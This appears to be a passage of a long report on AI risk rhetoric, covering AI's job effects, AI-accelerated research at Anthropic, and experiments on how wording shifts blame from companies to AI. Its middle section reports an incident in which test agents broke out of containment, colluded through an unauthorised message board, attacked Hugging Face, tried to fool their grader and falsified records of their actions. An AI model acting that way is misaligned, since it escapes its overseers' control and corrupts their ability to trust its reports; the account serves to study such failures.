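The institute's question about jobs and its verb "obsolete" both concern people whose skills employers no longer need. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their study and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their paper, however, begins *No Widespread Displacement*. Employers may be hiring fewer beginners for work that AI can now do, such as simple programming, while keeping experienced staff. The gap could also have other causes, since young people are usually the first to suffer when an industry stops hiring.

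METR explains in its account of its tests why a rapid rise in ability might not lead to mass unemployment. Jobs are seldom a series of well-defined tasks, because they also involve dealing with other people, knowing a project's history and meeting standards that no program can score. An AI system able to do a well-defined task that takes a freelancer eight hours may still be unable to do an eight-hour day of office work.

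Hanna and Bender describe a different way in which a skill loses its value, where employers lay off people in stable jobs and hire them back at lower pay to correct the output of automated systems. Screenwriters and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over this prospect. Here the employer makes the old job obsolete even though the machine cannot do it properly. This supports the critics' preference for naming employers, and it means the harm could occur without the abilities the institute warned about.

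### Replace

The most detailed evidence on whether AI systems "replace" people comes from AI research itself. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. On Anthropic's scale, "leads" means that the system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that none of its research had reached the next level, full autonomy, in which a system identifies a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with nobody involved.

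METR spent eleven weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate was also very uncertain. But Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used the models as assistants, and that the work seldom advanced through wholly autonomous contributions. METR saw signs that this would change soon.

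That is some evidence for a premise of Good's 1965 argument, that machines would help design better machines. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz listed ways the extrapolation could be wrong, including bottlenecks that nobody has hit yet. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months but had no confidence in that conclusion, because its view had changed several times during the investigation.

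Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Hanna and Bender's complaint about trade secrecy therefore still applies, although an independent body has now seen the data and supports the estimate. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

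The evidence from Anthropic is far from showing that AI systems "replace" humans in the letter's larger sense, in which one kind of being succeeds another. The researchers are still there, setting the goals and working faster.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI systems acted against the wishes of the people running them, something none of the figures above involve. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when agents built on them broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 37-page account. OpenAI also let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days.

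Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) gives a higher figure for the number of agents on the board, in the thousands.

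The investigators also tried to establish what the agents were aiming at. Many of those that started looking for a way to cheat had a task made impossible by an unnoticed mistake in the test. They tried to find a general way to fool the program that marked their work. The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how this program worked, rather than by stealing the answers. The agents joined in even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Much of this effort went into evading a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

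"Motivated" has its functional sense here, meaning that the agents selected actions that seemed likely to get them a passing score. This is close to Wiener's example of a machine that wins on points at the expense of what its owners want. The investigators quote one agent's reasoning text, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and describe agents expressing great excitement. A model that has learned from human writing will produce such sentences whether or not it feels excited, so the text is poor evidence of feeling, though it is useful for explaining the agent's next actions.

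The investigators acknowledge that they had to leave much of the analysis of over a thousand very long transcripts to "often-unreliable" AI agents, and that a small part of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction. Their counts are probably sound, but their account of the agents' aims is less certain because they inferred it from text.

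The incident supports the institute on one important point. The letter described systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and OpenAI did not foresee the agents' cooperation or manage to contain them. The agents also got around people who had tried to restrain them, which is closer to "outsmart" than any test score is. But their behaviour was aimed at getting a passing mark, and nothing in the investigators' conclusions suggests an attempt to gain power over people. The agents were much narrower than the minds in the letter's third question, though they still did real damage.

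Critics can describe the same events with OpenAI as the subject of every sentence. OpenAI chose to test hacking and used a model it described as highly persistent. It gave agents broken tasks, ran tens of thousands of them at once and failed to isolate them. This account is true, and it would guide a regulator better than the story of a machine rebellion. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that new risks would arise mainly from connecting language models to other software, and they recommended product safety methods. They were largely right about where the risk would come from, but they were thinking of outsiders hacking an AI assistant, and in July the AI systems did the hacking.

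The alarmed reading depends on what the company could have done differently. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". Axios reported that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments. It also reported that, according to researchers, better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If the researchers are correct, the description "OpenAI failed to contain its agents" leaves out the important point that a more careful company might also have failed, though it could still have decided not to run the test.

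The July attack was one of several lapses. In September OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI systems and promised to publish regular reports on such behaviour.

### Fear as marketing

In 2023 the complaint was that the institute had accidentally advertised OpenAI's product, but by 2026 critics were accusing AI companies of deliberately frightening people. A BBC article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* describes the theory that talk of apocalypse distracts people from the damage these companies are already doing. Technology leaders reply that they are warning about an inevitable future. Bender told the BBC that the warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", a remark quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).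 Vallor worried that presenting the dangers as almost supernatural makes people feel powerless, as though only the companies could protect them.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". He argues that companies could build very useful products on generative AI without any fear of causing a catastrophe, so they should stop posing as reluctant stewards of something unavoidable. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly attacked Anthropic's June statement that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, treating the statement as a way to manufacture trust.

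The companies now use the institute's vocabulary. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, the company's chief scientist recalls calling these models "an alien mind". He also explains that training a model mostly means improving its ability to predict the next piece of text, which is roughly how Bender would describe it. He then claims that this has led to "transformative capabilities" in mathematics and cybersecurity, which nobody could have been sure of in advance. A company that sells such systems has an obvious interest in calling them minds, and the essay did not need the phrase.

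Some of the companies' claims do deserve the word "unsubstantiated". Examples are the polls of Anthropic's staff and conclusions whose evidence the company has blacked out, particularly as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its work. But the Hugging Face attack did take place, whatever OpenAI gained or lost from the publicity. It affected another business, and outsiders have read the transcripts.

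The marketing theory is about motives, and a company can profit from a warning that is true. The theory also doesn't easily explain why warnings would help sales, since many customers don't find today's products frightening. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts these customers with employees who watch the newest models all day and regard the danger as "a clear reality, not hype". It observes that when companies tell the public that future systems could be vastly more powerful, the obvious response is to ask why they are racing to build them. Goudarzi raised the same objection to the extinction statement in 2023, and better evidence of danger makes it harder for the companies to answer.

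## Experiments on whether wording shifts blame from companies

If the critics are right that describing AI as an agent shifts responsibility away from companies, people who read that a machine caused harm will blame its maker less than people who read that the maker caused it. Psychologists tested the same idea on ordinary accidents long before the 2023 letter, and several teams have since tested it with AI.

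### Accidents told with and without a person

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a short story about a restaurant fire. In one version Mrs Smith "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth". In the other, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". In both versions Mrs Smith was reaching for her napkin at the time, so readers could work out that she had knocked the candle over.

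Students who read that she toppled the candle blamed her more, at 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.01 for the others. They also wanted her to pay more of the restaurant's $1,500 bill, $935 compared with $689. In a second study, 179 students read how much blame an independent panel had assigned to her. The panel's verdict affected the payment more than the wording did, raising it from $426 when the panel found little blame to $974 when it found a lot, but the wording still made a difference of about $150.

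Fausey and Boroditsky then tested an event that people already knew. At the 2004 Super Bowl, Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. In the study, 589 people online read either that he "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore", and some also watched the video. Readers gave Timberlake 39% of the blame when the text said he tore it and 30% when it said the bodice tore, whether or not they had seen the video. The wording did not change what they thought Jackson or the broadcaster, CBS, deserved, and neither version mentioned CBS.

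Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, published their plan in advance, repeated the two fire studies in English with a large American sample and got the same results. With Croatian students they found a smaller effect on blame and no effect on the payment.

These experiments are good evidence that people get less blame when a sentence leaves them out. That supports Goudarzi's complaint about the extinction statement, which leaves out the people who build AI. The experiments are weaker evidence about wording that presents AI as an agent, because readers would not blame a candle but might blame an AI system in the company's place.

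### The "Dr. A.I." story

The closest test of the critics' prediction is Petersen and Almor (2025), *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They wrote two versions of a story in which a chatbot made by a company called Health A.I. gives dangerous advice. Several patients end up in hospital and one dies. In the agent version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", which the company had "designed" and which used "the company's data".

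Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, explain why such a change might matter. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker, and readers usually assume that speakers mean what they say. They suggest that this grammar may strengthen the impression of a mind without causing it.

Petersen and Almor recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes and dropped 35 who did not finish or could not recall the story. The remaining 122 rated how responsible the company, the AI and the patients were, from 1 to 100. These were the average ratings:

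| Who was responsible | Agent wording (57 students) | Instrument wording (65 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The critics predict that agent wording lowers the company's responsibility rating, but the company's average rating was almost three points higher with that wording. Petersen and Almor nevertheless concluded that agent wording led students to assign more responsibility to the AI and less to the company. They considered averages a poor summary of the ratings because many students chose exactly 0, 50 or 100. They instead used a regression designed for ranked answers, which also accounted for each student's self-reported experience with AI.

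In that regression, only students with little experience held the AI more responsible under agent wording. The p-value was 0.032, so if the effect of wording did not depend on experience, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 3% of the time. Petersen and Almor also reported that agent wording lowered the company's responsibility, mostly among students with more experience.

A regression of this kind can detect effects that would cancel out in an average if wording pushed novices one way and experienced people the other. Petersen and Almor had predicted that novices would be more susceptible. They cite some precedent from Kopp and colleagues, who found that human-like descriptions of a robot affected factory workers but not technology students.

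But the regression cannot show that blame moved from the company to the AI. The same readers would have to blame the AI more and the company less, whereas by Petersen and Almor's own account, novices blamed the AI more and experienced students blamed the company less. The signs of the published results also raise doubt, because they follow the same pattern for the company as for the AI. If the two regressions were set up alike, novices blamed both the AI and the company more under agent wording. That would agree with the raw averages and contradict the paper's conclusion.

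The sample was also too small to rule out an effect that matters. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the company's rating under agent wording between about 5 points lower and about 11 points higher than under instrument wording. The students' experience made a much bigger difference than the wording. The quarter with the least experience gave the AI an average of 60 points for responsibility, compared with 34 from the quarter with the most.

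The two stories were not a clean comparison of the wordings in the critics' dispute either. Only the agent version mentioned "an error". The instrument version still named Dr. A.I. as the source of the bad advice, whereas the critics would have preferred something like "Health A.I. gave patients dangerous advice through its chatbot". Both versions also ended with the news that the victims' families were preparing a large lawsuit against the company, which probably drew attention to the company regardless of the earlier wording.

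### Wording, credit and trust

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examined credit for art rather than blame for harm, starting from a portrait made with AI that Christie's had sold for $432,000. People who saw the AI as more human-like gave it more responsibility and divided the credit among the people involved differently. Describing the AI as an agent or as a tool changed how human-like it seemed, which affected how people assigned responsibility. This supports the critics better than the Dr. A.I. study does, because the wording itself made the difference. However, people may assign credit for a picture differently from how they assign blame for a death.

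The 2023 DAIR statement also claimed that human-like language makes people trust AI output too readily. Inie, who wrote the 2026 guide to wording with Bender, tested a version of this claim with Druga and other colleagues. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), they showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI systems in either human-like or plain language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the systems described in human-like terms. Trust depended more on the kind of product in combination with the kind of human-like wording.

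This is evidence against a general effect of wording on trust, but a word like "understands" may still sway people in advertisements for some products. The study also measured people's first impression of a product they had only read about, whereas DAIR was concerned about people who use a chatbot and believe its answers. The chatbot's fluent text may increase their trust more than any description of the chatbot does.

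### A machine with a name and a hobby

Minjoo Joo, a social psychologist at Sookmyung Women's University in Seoul, studied an intermediate step in the critics' argument, the belief that the machine has a mind. Earlier research on robots suggested that this belief matters. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Hinds and colleagues in which people blamed a human-like robot for a failed task more than they blamed a machine-like one.

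In the first study in Joo (2024), *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, 180 people read about AI systems that had done something wrong, such as labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 8% to the AI and 35% to the company. People who thought the AI had more of a mind gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. This was only a correlation, so Joo then ran two experiments in which some participants read about an AI with a personality.

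In one experiment, 163 participants read about an AI that decided which hospital staff should get a vaccine first, or a similar AI that censored the news. One group read a human-like version, in which the AI was Tay, a tall man of 30 who enjoyed hiking, had a dog and loved Star Wars. The other group read about a nameless program. Participants then rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. Readers of the human-like version gave the AI 3.03, against 2.36 for the others. They did not blame the company less, giving it 6.04 against 5.63, although this difference could easily be chance.

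In the other experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some learned that it was called Tony, could "make intentional decisions" and played the guitar in its spare time. This time participants had to divide a fixed 100% of the responsibility, as in the first study. The AI's share was 10.2% with this personality and 5.8% without it, while the company's share was 23.2% with it and 29.5% without it.

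The method of asking can produce this contradiction even if nobody changes their opinion of the company. Imagine a reader who thinks that the company deserves 6 points of blame out of 7 and the AI 2 points. If this reader must divide 100% between the two in the same proportion, the company gets 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. Now suppose that the AI's name and hobbies persuade the reader that it deserves 3 points, while the company still deserves 6:

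| | AI without a personality | AI with a personality |
|---|---|---|
| Company, rated freely | 6 out of 7 | 6 out of 7 |
| AI, rated freely | 2 out of 7 | 3 out of 7 |
| Company's share of 100% | 75% | 67% |
| AI's share of 100% | 25% | 33% |

The reader is just as angry with the company as before, but the company's share of the blame has fallen by 8 points because the AI's share has risen. Converting Joo's free ratings into shares of the total has a similar effect. The company's share falls slightly, from 30.0% to 29.6%, even though its rating went up.

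This arithmetic explains only part of Joo's last result. If the AI's extra 4.4 points in the video story had come from everyone else in proportion, the company would have lost about 1.4 points, but it lost 6.3. The rest could be a real shift of blame or chance in a small sample. The p-value for the company's loss was 0.045 on a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.09. Joo had not predicted which party would receive less blame, which weakens the case for a one-sided test. Joo advises caution because the results depended on the method, and notes that the company always received more blame than the AI.

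The better way of asking depends on how the answer will be used. People who must divide damages between several parties have a fixed total to share out, but a voter deciding whether to support stricter rules for AI companies can be angry with a machine and its maker at once. The open letters were addressed to the public and called for rules, so the free ratings are the better guide to the critics' charge, and they do not support it.

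Joo's free ratings went up for every party when the AI had a personality, though only the AI's increase was statistically reliable. If the other increases are real, they may have occurred because people expect more care from someone who builds a more capable machine.

Joo's treatment also went far beyond the language of the letters by giving the AI a dog and a favourite film. The letters' phrase "nonhuman minds" suggests only that an AI has a mind.

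### When the machine chooses what to do

Some researchers have varied what the AI does in a story while keeping the style of description roughly the same. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) wrote a story in which a user asks an AI system to make money, the system hacks bank accounts, and somebody loses money. About 160 people read one of three versions and rated the user's and the AI's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

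| What happens in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack bank accounts | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI decides to seek influence, and hacks to get money for it | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Readers moved a great deal of blame from the user to the AI when the AI chose the method, and almost no more when it also chose the goal. The first shift was far larger than any that wording alone produced in the Dr. A.I. study, but a change in the facts ought to change people's judgement. A user who asked for money is less to blame than one who asked for a robbery. If an AI system really did select a harmful method that nobody had asked for, saying so is accurate, and a reader who then moves some blame from the user to the system has not been misled by the wording.

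Carro and Lagnado also ran a version that included the AI's developer. Readers judged the developer to be a major cause of the harm, even though it was far removed from the hacking in the chain of events. Mentioning the developer reduced the causal role that readers gave the user, but not the one they gave the AI. Readers can therefore hold a company responsible in a story where the AI acts on its own, provided that the story mentions the company. This agrees with Fausey and Boroditsky's finding about Mrs Smith, and it suggests that writers who want companies to answer for AI should name them, whether or not they also make the AI the subject of a verb.

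In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) had 513 American participants read about "Jarvis", who used a fertiliser that could pollute the local groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that "can take his own decisions". People thought the act equally wrong in all three cases, and their judgements depended far more on whether Jarvis had known about the side effect. But Carro and Lagnado report that the robot got less blame than the person or the company.

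That result comes closest to the critics' fear that some blame disappears when a machine takes a company's place. But participants judged only the robot, Jarvis, and not Shill & Co., the farming business it worked for. They might have assigned the rest of the blame to the company.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, did let people blame two parties. In three studies with 628 participants, a human and a machine each acted on their own in settings such as driving, medicine and war. People blamed whichever had broken a rule, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, blaming one more meant blaming the other less, so a trade-off between human and machine is possible. But the human in these stories was acting alongside the machine, like a driver or a doctor, and had not built or sold it.

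### Who takes the blame when people work with machines

People who hand a job to a machine may escape some blame if it goes wrong. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this in a laboratory in Germany with real money. Each of the 149 participants solved visual puzzles, then chose whether someone else's payment would depend on the participant's own answers or on a substitute's. The substitute was another participant for one group and an algorithm for the other. The algorithm made as many mistakes as the participants did.

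Afterwards, participants could add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or take up to €4 away. When the result was bad, they gave an average of €1.30 to decision-makers who had relied on the algorithm and €0.85 to those who had relied on their own answers. In the group where the substitute was a person, the averages were similar, at €0.83 for decision-makers who had relied on the substitute and €0.73 for those who had relied on their own answers. Feier and colleagues concluded that people can shed guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

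The effect was small and barely significant (p = 0.041). The researchers compared people who delegated with people who did not separately within each group, but a difference that is significant in one group and not in the other does not prove that the groups differ. Participants chose the algorithm about as often as the human substitute, so they did not exploit the leniency. Still, this is the only one of these experiments in which judging somebody changed what that person earned.

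*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, April 2026) suggests the opposite. In four studies, about 1,800 participants in total imagined a bank employee who assesses loans with either a human colleague or an AI system. The team makes a serious mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants, and nobody can tell which member caused it. Participants held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so even when they imagined being the employee themselves, which gave them a reason to blame the machine.

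Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as having less autonomy than a human colleague and therefore expected the employee to be the one using judgement. Differences in how much of a mind people saw in the AI did not explain the result. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies, so it is unlikely to be an accident. Users can also get more blame in other settings. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* describes an experiment with 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. The British participants blamed people more for harmful text if they had used a language model to write it.

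The German and Australian results are compatible because the situations differ. In the German experiment, the person handed over the whole task and everybody knew that the algorithm had made the mistake. In the Australian one, the bank employee stayed on the job and nobody knew who was at fault. A company that lets AI agents work without anyone approving their steps is more like the German case, and one that keeps an employee beside the machine is more like the Australian case. That employee may become Elish's moral crumple zone, but agent wording would not be the cause.

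### Where the blame goes when the AI cannot have it

Another experiment tested how people reassign blame they have placed on an AI system. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, in which generative AI had helped with a fake kidnapping, produced a weight-loss plan, leaked a manuscript or deleted a business's data. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that ran it. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be legally at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

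About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. This was much more common in the cases where the company had clearly contributed to the harm. One participant gave an AI system 65% of the fault because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35% but reasoned that it could only delete files "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

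Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether the company would inherit the AI's share. In one example, three participants had all given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. When the AI was no longer an option, they made different choices:

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
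| The victim and the user take more than that | 25% | 30% | 45% |

In 71 (73%) of the 97 analysed case judgements where participants had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. This is the strictest count, because it treats proportional growth in their shares as a loss for them. The looser count, which includes only shifts beyond proportional growth, gives 26 of 95 (27%).

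This is the best evidence that blaming a machine can help the company behind it. The company gained because a rule removed the machine from the list and people then redistributed its share, and the victim could lose compensation as a result. Critics describe a different mechanism. Seeing AI as human-like was not obviously the cause either. People who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were barely more likely to blame the AI in these cases, with correlations of only about 0.1. But Nguyen and colleagues asked about those everyday systems at the end of the study, not about the system in each case. They also did not vary the wording, so the experiment cannot show whether a different description would have led fewer people to blame the AI.

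### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | Participants and comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Fausey and Boroditsky | 236 students; Mrs Smith or the candle as subject | Blame 4.83 v 4.01 out of 7; payment $935 v $689 |
| Tonković and colleagues | American adults and Croatian students; same story | Confirmed in English; mixed in Croatian |
| Petersen and Almor | 122 students; AI as agent or instrument | Company 72.1 v 69.3, AI 49.9 v 49.1 out of 100 |
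| Epstein and colleagues | AI-made art; AI as agent or tool | Wording changed how human-like the AI seemed and how people assigned responsibility |
| Inie and colleagues | 954 people; human-like or plain description | No overall difference in trust |
| Joo, free ratings | 163 people; AI with or without a personality | AI 3.03 v 2.36, company 6.04 v 5.63 out of 7 |
| Joo, fixed total | 101 people; AI with or without a personality | AI 10.2% v 5.8%, company 23.2% v 29.5% |
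| Carro and Lagnado | About 160 people; AI or user chooses to hack | AI 73.7 v 47.4, user 49.7 v 86.7 out of 100 |
| Stuart and Kneer | 513 people; a person, company or robot pollutes | Equally wrong in all three cases |
| Meier and colleagues | 628 people; a human or machine breaks a rule | Blame followed the broken rule |
| Feier and colleagues | 149 people; bad result from an algorithm or from oneself | Average reward €1.30 v €0.85 |
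| Nyilasy and colleagues | About 1,800 people; AI or human teammate | Employee 7 to 14 points more responsible with an AI |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 199 people; AI can be at fault, then cannot | 36% blamed the AI; company often did not inherit its share |

Testing the critics' charge requires comparing ways of describing an AI system. Only Epstein and colleagues, Inie and colleagues, and Petersen and Almor did this, and only Petersen and Almor asked about a company's responsibility for a harm. Joo's experiments are the next most relevant, because a personality is a kind of description. The other experiments concern what people think of machines that act, so they help in judging how readers might respond to a true account of an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

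### The letters themselves

None of these experiments used a sentence from an open letter on AI risk, and none involved a catastrophe. Carro and Lagnado's story of an AI system that seeks influence over society comes closest, but the harm in it is stolen money, and the harm in the Dr. A.I. story is one person's death.

The letters also differ from these stories in ways that could change the result in either direction. Readers of the stories judge who is at fault for harm that has already happened, whereas the letters warn about possible harm and call on people to prevent it. Readers of the letters may therefore think less about fault and more about who could stop the danger, which would make them more likely to name the companies. Each story also has few characters, so the company is easy to notice, but readers of the 2023 letter have to connect "we" and "AI labs" with particular firms. Reading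 one short story is also weak evidence of the effect of seeing AI described as a mind for years.

The missing experiment would be simple to run. Some readers could see the institute's question about "nonhuman minds", and others could see the same warning with OpenAI and Google named instead of "minds". A third version could keep "minds" and also name the companies, to separate the effect of human-like language from the effect of leaving the makers out. All readers would then rate how responsible the companies should be for any harm and how strictly governments should regulate them, on separate scales that need not add up to a fixed total. Tests of which messages make people pay attention to AI risks measure something else, because a reader can be alarmed and still have no view on who is responsible.

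The sample would have to be much larger than Petersen and Almor's. If ratings of the company varied as much as the ratings in their study, the experiment would need about 330 readers for each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 5 points out of 100.

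## What surveys, interviews and text counts show about the language

Some of the critics' claims are about the public as a whole, so experiments on blame cannot test them. Narayanan and Kapoor said the 2023 letter drew attention and resources away from harms that AI was already causing. The long list of signers also gave the impression that thousands of experts expected machine minds to replace us. Surveys and interviews can help check both points, and counts of published text can show how often writers describe AI in human-like terms.

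### Whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms

The complaint about distraction is older than the letter. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one expert mentioned the books of Tegmark and Bostrom and said that a vivid story is easy to talk about but isn't necessarily "where the greatest risk lies". The complaint grew louder in June 2023, after the extinction statement. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and critics in the *Washington Post* who accused those worried about extinction of ignoring other kinds of catastrophe.

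Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ.

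Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each. They realised that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so they asked about the two separately in the second study and asked all three questions in the third. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

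| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Immediate harm is likely within ten years (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

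Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm rose, though mostly by amounts that could be due to chance. If extinction warnings distracted people from these harms, the ratings should have fallen. The seventh, the impact rating in May, fell by 0.42 points, a drop that narrowly missed significance after the correction. That rating did not fall in June, when the sample was larger. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the June effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so any distraction was probably small.

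In June, all the groups, including the one that had just read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The article's title slightly overstates the findings. In the results section, Hoes and Gilardi report mixed effects on immediate harms and write only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

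The experiments also measured how highly people rated different dangers, which is slightly different from the attention the critics had in mind. People can rate two dangers highly at the same time, just as Joo's participants could blame both a company and its machine. Attention is more limited, because a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has only so many days for hearings. The experiments also measured the opinions of members of the public straight after they had read a few headlines. Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislators, funders or editors, whose attention the critics were most worried about.

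Officials' actions in 2023 give a mixed picture. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. At the British government's summit at Bletchley Park a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk concerned misuse, unexpected advances and loss of control, and one concerned harms to society such as bias. The organisers argued that other international bodies were already dealing with those harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords later called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

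The headlines warned about different things but made AI sound equally human-like. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of subject matter and human-like wording. Articles about catastrophe changed Americans' views substantially, while human-like wording hardly changed them.

### Which warnings make people want to act

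A person can believe that AI might end humanity and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. These repeated choices show how the messages rank and how far apart they are.

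Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk did worst. The low score for mental health came mostly from one message, in which a speaker said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message the theme would have scored about zero, so the results depend heavily on which three sentences were chosen for each theme.

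The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and aim to build public pressure for AI regulation. They believe the danger of extinction is real, so they had no reason to want messages about it to fail. But they did want to show that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead, themes they had already identified in their own survey. In their abstract, they call existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it ranks fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

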